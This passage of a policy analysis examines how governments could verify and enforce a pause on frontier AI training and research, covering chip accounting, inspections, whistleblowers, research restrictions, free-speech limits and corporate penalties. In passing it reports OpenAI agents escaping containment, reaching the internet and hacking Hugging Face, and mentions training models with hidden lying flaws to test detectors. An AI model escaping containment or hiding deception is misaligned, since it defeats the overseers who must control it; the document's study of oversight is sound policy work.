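| 10^26 | 8,000 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 1 in 440 |

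Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, about enough for a bomb, however many tonnes a plant handles. Inspectors can count chips one by one, which is more exact than measuring plutonium dissolved in acid. Even so, no inspectorate is likely to account for all but 80 of the world's chips, so some undetected capacity is nearly certain at MIRI's limit.

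Most chips missing from the records would probably be broken, wrongly recorded or in the hands of small firms, so a gap does not prove that a secret project exists. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the gap as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Searching for sites lowers that limit. A single site with 350,000 H100s would draw about 490 megawatts, far above the level at which an analyst could find it in satellite images. Keeping each site below 10,000 chips would require at least 35 sites, and the people who built and ran each one would know about it.

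### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each site keep a log of its work. Inspectors would verify as much of the log as they could, then ask whether the unexplained time was long enough for a violation.

For example, a 20-megawatt site with 14,300 H100s can perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations in a year. To show that the site had not carried out a run of 10^25 operations, its owner would have to account for all but about 5.5 per cent of that capacity. For a limit of 10^24, the unexplained part would have to be below about 0.55 per cent. Owners of larger sites would need even more complete logs.

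An inspector could test the log by repeating a sample of the recorded work and checking that the results matched. Repeating the work requires the developer's code and data, so Scher and Thiergart would do it in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them. They call this "a tall order". Inspectors could also try to infer the type of work from power use and other outside measurements. Scher and Thiergart doubt this would work against a government trying to mislead inspectors, unless the inspectors could also see some of the code.

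They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. During training, groups of chips must keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, one full exchange can be 200 gigabytes. Answering questions produces mostly text, which takes only a few bytes per word. An inspector could let chips communicate freely within groups of, for example, 128, but give each group a very slow link to the outside. At one megabyte per second, which is ample for text, one full exchange would take more than two days, and a large training run involves many thousands of them. Inspectors would need physical access to install the limits but would not have to read any code. The limits will become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication, and they would also hinder lawful work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

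The line between training and use is becoming less clear. In much of today's training, a model writes answers, which looks like ordinary use, and then learns from the ones that score well. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover this later stage of training and the running of finished models.

When inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, they can have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as a last resort, and it is the main reason they are confident about known sites. Scher and Thiergart, who want ordinary use to continue, consider detecting forbidden computing difficult. A government could therefore verify a complete shutdown of large sites much more easily than a halt on training alone, but the shutdown would deprive people of AI services they already use.

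### What works today

Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart describe need years of research before anyone can use them. But the two researchers argue that access can often replace technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a building can check whether chips are there, so the chips don't need to report their own location.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | In use | Small sites; what the chips are doing |
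| Electricity records | Available now, if utilities cooperate | Other steady users look similar |
| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | Available now, with access | Undeclared sites |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Feasible now, if the producing countries agree | Chips sold earlier |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment | Training that needs less communication |
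| Repeating logged work | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Trade secrets |
| Tamper-proof processors attached to chips | One design might take under two years | Unproven against governments |
| Location reports from chips | Needs new chips or added processors | Theft of the secret key |

The attached processor could record what is in a chip's memory and confirm that it matches the declared work, without revealing that work. Technicians could add it to existing chips, so a government would not have to wait for the present stock to wear out while suppliers keep adding chips that lack such devices. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

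Both papers leave large questions open. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement to work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, and say that legal and commercial obstacles may stop a scheme before technical ones do. They also do not explain how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

### Inspection powers in the British bill

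ControlAI's draft bill would give Britain some of these tools within its own borders. The Home Secretary could designate any supplier of AI computing capacity for regulation, starting with those that have a large share of the national total. The supplier would have to keep a register of customers, recording how much computing each received and, "so far as is known", what it was for. It would also have to send the government regular returns showing its total capacity and which customers took more than a set share.

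Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it knew or suspected was breaking the law. Banks have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering. British firms file more than 800,000 reports a year under that system, mostly because reporting is safer than staying silent. Officials should find the new reports easier to handle because there are far fewer suppliers of AI computing than bank accounts, and particularly because the Home Secretary would have to publish guidance on what counts as suspicious.

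The registers would have gaps. The bill does not require suppliers to record each chip's serial number or location, so officials could not tell from the registers alone how many chips are missing. It also does not require suppliers to ask what a customer wants the computing for. A company that runs its own chips would apparently have to report its total capacity but not what it used the chips for. Ministers could fill part of the gap through the rules on returns.

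The bill's strongest detection power is the challenge inspection. The Home Secretary could order one, without needing a court warrant, at any business with duties under the monitoring rules, or wherever there were reasonable grounds to suspect that certain offences had been or would be committed. Inspectors could enter at a reasonable time, examine equipment, copy records and demand explanations. They could also require the company to let them test an AI system in private and forbid the company to keep the results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the next test. The Home Secretary could separately order a company to preserve evidence.

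This is much more than the nuclear test-ban treaty provides before it enters into force. But inspectors can use the power to enter only after a register or an informant has supplied an address.

### Employees who report a hidden site

Builders, electricians, chip suppliers and engineers all know things that a satellite cannot show. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of rule. Some arithmetic shows why size matters here too. If *n* people know about a hidden site and each has a probability *p* of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is:

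1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person who knows about a site has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, a site known to 100 people has a 63 per cent chance of exposure within a year, and a site known to ten has a chance of about 10 per cent. If each person's chance is 2 per cent, these figures rise to 87 and 18 per cent. The true chances are probably lower, because an organiser would choose people unlikely to talk. The Soviet biological weapons programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention for 14 years before an insider exposed it.

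Legal protection removes some of the reasons insiders have for staying silent. Under the British bill, the government would have six months to set up anonymous reporting channels, make retaliation a crime, and grant immunity from prosecution to those who reported in good faith and had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Immunity matters because an engineer who works on a forbidden project may also be guilty of an offence. A separate scheme would reduce the liability of anyone who gave useful information about another person's offence before coming under investigation.

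The bill offers informants no money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and some have received tens of millions of dollars. A reward that large could make up for a lost career, which matters a lot in an industry where a few companies employ most of the specialists and pay them partly in shares. It would also attract false or speculative tips, which investigators would need staff to sort through.

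Rewards paid out of fines won't work if a government runs the hidden site, because there will be no fine to share. The informant may also need asylum more than money. A treaty could require its members to offer both.

### The surveillance objection

This monitoring would give governments a detailed view of who is computing what. Officials could use it to watch political opponents or favour domestic companies, and inspectors might leak trade secrets or, in an international scheme, pass them to a rival state. Governments also tend to extend powers created for one danger to others, so the tax authorities and the police could end up using a register of people who rent AI chips.

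Supporters can answer that the monitoring concerns specialised industrial equipment. The British bill covers chips designed mainly to speed up AI, not ordinary laptops, and inspectors could not use the challenge power to enter private homes. Officials could use the information they obtained only for purposes under the bill or to investigate and prosecute offences. Some methods also reveal very little. Counting chips does not reveal what they are used for, and a location check can show which region a chip is in without giving its address.

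This answer is more convincing if the limit is high, because inspectors could then concentrate on the thousand or so largest data centres, whose owners are mostly big companies that already deal with regulators. With a limit as low as MIRI's, they would also have to inspect clusters as small as 17 chips in universities and small firms. As training methods improved, they would have to inspect even smaller clusters, and there would be pressure to end the British bill's exemption for private homes. Parliament could also later remove the restrictions on how officials use the information already in the registers. Requiring officials to delete old records, and a judge to approve inspections based only on suspicion, would reduce that risk but slow enforcement.

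## Enforcing a ban on research itself

A limit on training weakens whenever somebody finds a method that needs fewer operations. The number needed is usually estimated to fall threefold each year, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. At the sixtyfold rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today could be trained under a limit of 10^24 within seven months. Barnett concludes that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. He works at MIRI, whose staff favour a halt and have written most of the detailed proposals for enforcing a halt on research.

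Limits on chips cannot enforce a ban on research, because much research needs very few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations, which eight H100s can perform in under four days. The MIRI draft treaty would let anyone own 16 H100s without inspection. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers need them because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a big one.

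The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Its technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which member countries could not fund, host, teach or publish. Research on a single application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

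### What inspectors would watch

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is the fullest study of how to check compliance with such a ban. Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, considers three kinds of offender: a secret government project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and academics working alone or with little money. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. They could keep running their existing models but not improve them. Inspectors would also track individuals with the relevant skills.

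Scher lists 28 methods in four groups and ranks them within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

| Target | Ranked first | Also on the list | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers | Intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | A small and loyal team |
| Declared organisations | Automated review of code | Resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, advance registration of research plans | Proving that inspectors saw all the code |
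| Declared chips | Review of training runs for new methods | Scanning what users ask models to do, running only approved models | Chips nobody has declared |
| Spread of models and methods | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Better security at AI companies | Many methods are small enough to memorise |

In the automated review, an AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. The system would have to be good at finding violations and hard to fool. Human auditors could work alongside it at the company, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

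Reviewing training runs may be the most useful of these methods. Suppose a secret team develops a better training technique on a few hidden chips. To use it at scale, the team needs a large cluster, and inspectors already monitor nearly all of those. If inspectors check every training run on those clusters for unfamiliar techniques, the team can use its discovery only on its hidden chips.

Interviews and inspections depend more on the host government. Under the MIRI draft, a researcher's home country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a scientist on a secret state project is unlikely to confess in front of one of that state's officials. Inspecting a suspected site would require a consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher suggests an international judge could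 approve searches instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a right to short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but no member has used it.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. Most methods for monitoring chips also need years of development. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban. The threat of prison would still deter many people, and Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

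### How many people can do the work

About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff. They reached this figure partly by counting the 2,708 contributors named in six companies' reports and allowing for companies that publish no such list. The number of critical staff is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a huge computing budget. An intelligence agency could follow a few hundred people closely and would probably notice if many of them left their jobs at once.

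This is probably still about right as a count of experts, but it no longer holds as a limit on how much research a secret project could do, because AI systems now do a growing share of the work. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research. If a ban left 1 to 10 per cent of 5,000 researchers at work, that would be 50 to 500 people. If AI made each of them ten times as productive, together they would produce 10 to 100 per cent of what the 5,000 produced before.

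Automation also makes a secret team harder to find. Barnett notes that the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He adds that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train. Using AI systems in place of researchers also means fewer colleagues who might report the work and fewer job departures that might reveal it. Governments could monitor AI systems more intensively than people without raising the same legal objections, but only if the systems run on chips that the governments know about.

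The MIRI draft therefore needs revision. It lets people keep running existing models, which its drafters wrote in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up research much. An agreement signed now would have to require either withdrawing some current models or monitoring what people use them for. Scher proposes keeping computer code below 5 per cent of a model's training data so that the model would be poor at research, but this could affect only future models.

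### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

The United States has restricted one field of knowledge this way since 1946. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government file.

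In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only public information. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret parts, and when the magazine refused, the government sued.

Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979). He accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected by a later court, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

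The court order lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government gave up after others published the information, and the article appeared in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. In a talk that the broadcaster MPR (1979) recorded that June, the magazine's editor described a Milwaukee newspaper reporter who had written about thermonuclear weapons after a week in public libraries. He said the order forbade him to reveal whether the reporter had got it right.

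Secrecy failed in this case, but Warren had pointed out that a country also needs a large and sophisticated industry to build the bomb. Anyone who read the article still faced controls on materials and factories. If a ban on AI research failed to keep a new training method secret, such controls would offer less protection, because someone who learned the method could try it on a few chips.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

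Cryptographers accepted a milder arrangement after facing legal threats. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned a professional society that presenting papers on encryption might lead to prosecution. The next year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. The office withdrew the order within months, after protests.

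*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the scheme that followed. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency could ask for cuts or a delay. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or do what the NSA asked. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it reached agreement with the authors in both cases. Davida, who sat on the group that designed the scheme, dissented because he feared it would become compulsory. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

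According to Wallerstein, cryptography differed from other fields in that only a few dozen people worked on it, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject. A similar scheme for AI would have to cover thousands of papers, and would miss the methods that companies never publish. It might suit a narrow subject with few experts, such as the cryptography research that the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt in 2026.

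### Free speech

American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a scheme to classify AI research would lead to such orders. To defend one, the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Judge Warren found that the hydrogen bomb article met this test, but no higher court reviewed his decision, and it does not bind other judges.

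Mark and Scher thought the government would need hard evidence for AI research to meet the test, and in September 2025 they knew of no destruction that AI had caused. The government now has better evidence, such as the OpenAI agents that escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, but it would still have to show how a particular paper would lead to a catastrophe. A treaty would not remove this obstacle, because American courts do not let treaties override constitutional rights.

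A government could instead ban the experiments but not the papers. American courts have often upheld limits on software based on what it does, including software that helps people make untraceable guns. Mark and Scher caution that a complete ban on AI development might still come close to a prior restraint. They consider a permit system safer if it has clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and if the government has to justify each refusal. But if only experiments were banned, people could still publish ideas for others to test in secret or abroad. The MIRI draft's ban on teaching and publishing prohibited research would cover such papers, but it is the part of the draft most likely to fail in an American court.

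### Vague boundaries and harm to other research

The MIRI draft's category, research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, is less clear than "atomic weapons" because applying it requires predicting where a discovery will lead, which even experts often cannot do. Researchers who risk prison will avoid legal work that resembles banned work. The US government has stretched such rules before, applying export controls to talks at scientific meetings inside the country because foreigners might be in the audience, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

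The best remedy is to let researchers ask before they start whether their work is allowed. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would answer questions about the boundary and could move it. Scher would have high-risk organisations register their plans in advance, so that researchers with approval would know their work was legal. This helps only if the answers come quickly. Under the ordinary American procedure that Mark and Scher describe, a major new rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 in public comment and 90 in a second review. If methods improve threefold a year, the number of operations needed for a given ability would halve in those eight months. Congress could exempt the agency from most of these steps, but outsiders would then have less chance to point out mistakes.

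Safety research would suffer too, because it often makes AI more useful. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also helped turn language models into popular products. A ban on all such research would slow the work that is supposed to end the pause. Supporters of a ban can reply that much safety research consists of testing existing models, which would remain legal, and that the rest could continue as controlled research. They can also point to the exemption for single applications, though it would not help a hospital or climate laboratory waiting for faster chips. The pause on virus research also covered scientists who only wanted to test vaccines, so a system of exemptions would need enough staff from the first day.

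### A paper that does both

Suppose a university team finds a way to train language models with a third of the usual operations. The team plans to use it for safety testing, by training hundreds of small models with a hidden flaw, such as lying about one subject, and seeing which tests find the flaw. Its paper describes both the training method and the tests.

The MIRI draft restricts methods that "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for advanced general-purpose AI, regardless of the researcher's intentions. It does not specify whether a threefold saving counts as dramatic. By the draft's figures, a method with that saving could let the owner of 16 H100s match a training run of 10^24 operations in about eight months instead of two years, which is a good reason to restrict it. But the saving might disappear in larger models, and testing this would require the kind of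 experiment that the ban forbids.

A sensible official would probably have the team publish the tests and their results, and give the training method to the inspectors, who could let other safety researchers use it on monitored chips. But outsiders would then find it harder to check the results, and a rival who heard that a threefold saving was possible would know it was worth looking for.

In the United States, officials would struggle to force the team to withhold the method, because a threefold saving falls far short of immediate and irreparable damage. They could more easily make review a condition of a grant or of access to monitored chips. The National Science Foundation did this in 1980, when it gave the cryptographer Leonard Adleman a grant that required him to withhold any potentially secret results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology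 objected to the same wording for one of its own researchers and negotiated different terms. A team with its own money and 16 chips could refuse the conditions and publish everything.

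## Penalties for companies

The data centre bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would forbid construction across the United States, but the version introduced in the Senate in March (S. 4214 on Congress Docket) sets no fine or prison term for anyone who builds anyway. It lets the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The power over permits is limited because towns, states and utilities grant most of the permissions a data centre needs, and the Energy Department grants very few.

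General law would fill part of the gap. The Justice Department could ask a federal judge for an injunction against the construction. In *Wyandotte Transportation Co. v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court let the government seek remedies that a statute on blocked waterways did not mention, so a court would probably not refuse an injunction just because the bill doesn't mention one. A judge can grant a temporary order within days and fine a developer who defies it for each day the work continues. Lying in answer to the Secretary's questions is already a crime. Lenders might act sooner than any court, since loan agreements usually require the borrower to obey the law.

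The bill's ban on exporting AI hardware may carry stronger penalties. If the Commerce Department enforced it through existing export rules, a company could face a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. But a developer would risk little by starting construction and waiting for the injunction. Congress could fix this by setting a daily fine that starts on the first day of building.

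### From stop-work orders to dissolution

Officials can usually stop a company quickly on modest evidence, but they need much stronger evidence and more time to punish it severely.

| Sanction | What officials must show | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-work order | Work that breaks a permit or building rule | Often the same day |
| Refusal of a permit or grid connection | That the rule covers the project | At once for new sites; no effect on running ones |
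| Suspension notice, British draft | Reasonable belief in an actual or likely breach, and a material risk | Once the company receives it |
| Emergency direction, British draft | Reasonable belief in a material risk to national security; no breach | Once the company receives it |
| Daily fine | Defiance of an injunction in the US; a conviction under the British draft | Weeks in the US; probably years in Britain |
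| Forfeiture of chips and models, British draft | A conviction | Probably years |
| Dissolution | A court judgment | Probably years, then winding up |

Fines for ignoring stop-work orders are small. In New York City, the first is $6,000, a tiny fraction of a large data centre's budget. The orders work mainly because contractors who ignore them can lose their licences. Cutting off the electricity would stop a running site within minutes, unless it had its own generators. Texas already requires new sites that use 75 megawatts or more to let their power be cut in a grid emergency, but a regulator would need a new law to cut power as a punishment.

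ControlAI's draft of the British bill has two faster powers. A suspension notice would let the Home Secretary make a company stop an activity or switch off equipment. An emergency direction would let the minister do the same to a company that had obeyed every rule, if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of skill at, for example, hacking. Suspension notices have no maximum length, so a minister could avoid the six-month limit on emergency directions by issuing a notice instead whenever a breach was arguable. The draft provides no appeal against either. A company could ask a court for judicial review, but the judge would mostly consider whether the minister had acted lawfully, and would look much less at whether the minister was right about the danger.

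The heavier British penalties all require a conviction. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company intended to develop superintelligence or was reckless about the risk, and the draft makes recklessness easier to prove. If the company's work materially improved one of the listed dangerous skills, the court presumes a substantial risk. If the company also ignored the government's precautions in a way connected to that risk, this establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. Even so, large corporate prosecutions in England often take years, and the chips could keep running throughout unless the minister had also issued a suspension notice.

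Under the draft, a court must order a convicted company to forfeit everything relevant to the offence, including models, training data, code, chips and all copies. The court must then have all of this destroyed, except what investigators need. Officials can watch the chips being shredded, but they could never be sure that nobody had kept a copy of the model. The draft also makes no exception for chips that someone else owns, so a cloud company that had rented them out in good faith could lose them. That risk gives cloud companies a strong reason to vet customers, but the forfeiture may breach their property rights.

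### How large the British fines are

Under the proposed *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026), a convicted company would pay up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the year before the offence, whichever is greater. If the offence continued, the court could add up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each further day. The same limits would apply to automated AI research, so prosecutors could act before a company got close to building superintelligence. Britain's Online Safety Act already sets the same maximum for social media companies. The paper notes that the European Union's AI Act sets a maximum of €35 million or 7 per cent.

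Turnover is a poor measure of what an AI company can afford. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had sold anything. A company like that would face a maximum fine of £18 million, and its daily fine, at 5 per cent of turnover, would be zero. A company whose sales triple in a year would pay at most about 3 per cent of its current turnover, because the court uses the previous year's figure.

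A parent company might also put forbidden work in a subsidiary with no sales. Under the draft, anyone who directs or controls work in Britain counts as taking part in it, so prosecutors could charge the parent and base the fine on its turnover if they could show that the parent made the decisions.

The draft lets ministers set the size of the fine for developers who ignore the required precautions. It also attaches that fine to a subsection that creates no offence, apparently because someone renumbered the clauses. Judges can correct an obvious drafting error, but they are reluctant to when the result is a criminal penalty.

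### Whether the fines would deter

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker developed this way of thinking about crime in 1968. The chance of punishment is lower than the chance of detection, because prosecutors must also bring a case and win it. If detection, prosecution and conviction are each 80 per cent likely, given the step before, *p* is only 51 per cent.

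A company with a turnover of £40 billion that used a one-gigawatt site, with about 714,000 H100s, for forbidden work would face a maximum fine of £4 billion, then about £5.5 million a day. Such a site might earn roughly £8 billion a year, or £22 million a day, based on figures that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, published in January 2026. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and annualised revenue of more than $20 billion, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. A contract between OpenAI and Oracle, reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, suggests a somewhat higher figure.

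The table shows the expected penalty if the company continues for a year, assuming its chips are worth about £17 billion. That figure is based on the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used for their limit on unmonitored clusters.

| Penalty | Full amount | Expected cost at a 25 per cent chance | Expected cost at a 75 per cent chance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines only | £6 billion | £1.5 billion | £4.5 billion | £8 billion |
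| Fines and forfeited chips | £23 billion | £5.7 billion | £17 billion | £8 billion |

Fines alone would not deter this company even if punishment were certain. Forfeiture would deter it at a 75 per cent chance of punishment, but not at 25 per cent. These figures overstate the company's gain because they count all the site's revenue without subtracting the costs of electricity and staff. They also assume that the site would otherwise stand idle. If the company could use it for lawful work instead, the gain would be only the extra money from the forbidden work.

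The fines are more effective against short offences, because most of the penalty applies from the first day. If the chance of punishment is 25 per cent, the forbidden work is profitable only if it lasts more than about 49 days. At 75 per cent, it must last more than about 169 days. A training run of 10^27 operations would take this site about 40 days, so the fine would deter it if the model were worth no more than the site usually earns in that time, around £900 million. A company that risked prosecution would presumably expect the model to be worth much more. If it expected £50 billion, it would not be deterred even if it were sure to be fined and to lose every chip.

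Delay weakens the penalty further. For a company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a fine paid in five years costs 62 per cent as much as the same fine paid today. Even a very large fine can fail to lower a company's share price. Facebook's shares rose in July 2019 on news that it would pay about $5 billion, around 9 per cent of the previous year's turnover, over its handling of users' data.

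The daily fine has a separate flaw, which is that £5.5 million is only a quarter of what the site earns each day. A company that already expects the main fine therefore still profits by carrying on. Legislators could instead set the daily fine per chip. At £50 for each H100-equivalent, the company would pay about £36 million a day for this site, well above the site's earnings, and the fine would work equally well against a start-up with no sales.

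The emergency direction may deter companies more than the fine. Closing the site for six months would cost the company about £4 billion in revenue, as much as the maximum fine, and the minister would not have to prove a breach. The draft provides no compensation if the minister turns out to be wrong. Companies would have strong reason to challenge these orders, and judges would probably want good evidence for them.

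This arithmetic does not apply neatly to accidents. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had got onto the internet in July 2026. Large fines encourage companies to watch their systems more closely, but also to hide what they find. The British draft would have ministers set up a self-reporting scheme within six months of the bill becoming law. The scheme would protect companies that reported an accidental result and could show they had taken the required precautions.

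### The corporate death penalty

Sanders and Casar propose a penalty that does not depend on turnover. Under their September summary, companies that violate the ban or the pause, or try to get round either, would be "subject to the corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Ganglani calls dissolution the maximum penalty a court could order, which suggests that judges could choose a milder one.

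States charter American companies, and many of the largest are chartered in Delaware. Delaware's attorney general can already ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, though states hardly ever do this to a big business. Federal judges can also order a company dissolved under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a 1970 law against organised crime, provided they protect the rights of innocent people.

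A company's property remains after the company is dissolved. In Delaware, a dissolved company continues for at least three years so that it can settle lawsuits, sell its property, pay its debts and give the rest to its shareholders. A court can appoint a receiver to do this. Unless Congress provided otherwise, the receiver would normally try to get the best price for the models and chips, and the highest bidder might well be a rival AI company. The researchers would look for jobs with the same rivals.

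The new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But a company could also face dissolution for breaking the pause with a less advanced model, and the sponsors' summary does not specify who would get that model or the chips. Adding the British rule on forfeiture would be useful. Officials would also need to secure the models on the day they file the case, because a company about to close may struggle to keep its security staff.

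The summary also sets the same penalty for breaking the pause as for building superintelligence. This is a weakness because a company that has already completed one forbidden training run has little reason to stop before the next. Congress could reserve dissolution for superintelligence and for repeated or deliberate breaches, and use fines and forfeiture for other breaches.

The bill would create a more precise tool once the pause ended. Stan reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the new department. If the department could suspend that charter, it could close a company's AI business without closing its other businesses.

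#### What convictions do to companies

Prosecutors often worry that a conviction alone will destroy a company. Their usual example is Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, which a jury convicted in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. Andersen gave up auditing public companies within weeks, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

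Gabriel Markoff (2013) tested the fear that a conviction will destroy a company in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. He followed publicly traded companies convicted in American federal courts from 2001 to 2010, and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Andersen was unusual because its business depended on trust, and a convicted firm could not audit public companies. Customers might keep buying an AI company's service after a conviction.

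Markoff's result suggests that a government could convict an AI company, fine it and take its chips without accidentally putting it out of business. It also means that a conviction is not much of a threat unless a serious penalty comes with it. The result does not prove that convictions are harmless, because prosecutors may have charged the companies they expected to survive and offered settlements to fragile ones, which would then be missing from his sample.

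### Whether a government would close a company it needs

Sceptics argue that no government would dissolve a company it depends on. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. A conviction could have led regulators to consider revoking its American bank's charter. The Justice Department settled for $1.9 billion and a promise to reform. Republican staff of a congressional committee found in 2016 that senior officials had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute, partly because they feared for the financial system.

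Some AI companies would be even harder to close. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, carries American astronauts and launches many of the country's military satellites. Dissolving Google's parent company over a training run would disrupt email, phones and internet search for billions of people.

A company that expects mercy will discount the threat. Suppose that dissolution would cost its shareholders £400 billion, that the chance of a conviction is 25 per cent, and that *q* is the chance that a court then really dissolves the company. The expected loss is:

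0.25 × *q* × £400 billion = *q* × £100 billion

For the penalty to outweigh a gain of £8 billion, *q* needs to be above only 8 per cent. For a gain of £50 billion, *q* has to be above 50 per cent, and the HSBC case gives companies good reason to think it would be lower.

Supporters of dissolution can reply that a government can close a company and keep its services running. When the British energy supplier Bulb, which had 1.6 million customers, collapsed in 2021, a court put it into special administration, and the government funded it until a rival bought the business the following year. An administrator could likewise keep an AI company's lawful models running for hospitals and other customers while officials destroyed the forbidden one. The threat of dissolution would be more credible because the public would lose very little when shareholders lost the company.

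This would be practical for a company that mainly sells access to AI models. For a conglomerate such as SpaceX or Google, it would be more realistic to make the company forfeit the chips and then sell its AI division. Congress would have to create a legal procedure and set aside money in advance for either plan. Both plans also depend on the government wanting the forbidden work to stop. If officials privately hoped to use the new model for defence, they could decline to prosecute.

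## Personal liability for officers

A chief executive cannot pass on a prison term to shareholders, who bear the cost of a company's fine. Sanders and Casar have a further reason to threaten individuals, because the executives who promised to pause risk nothing personally by breaking that promise. In their September announcement, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they complained that none of the companies that had promised to pause had "taken meaningful steps to back up these words".

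An officer who thinks only of personal advantage will obey a pause if

*p* × *y* × *V* > *g*

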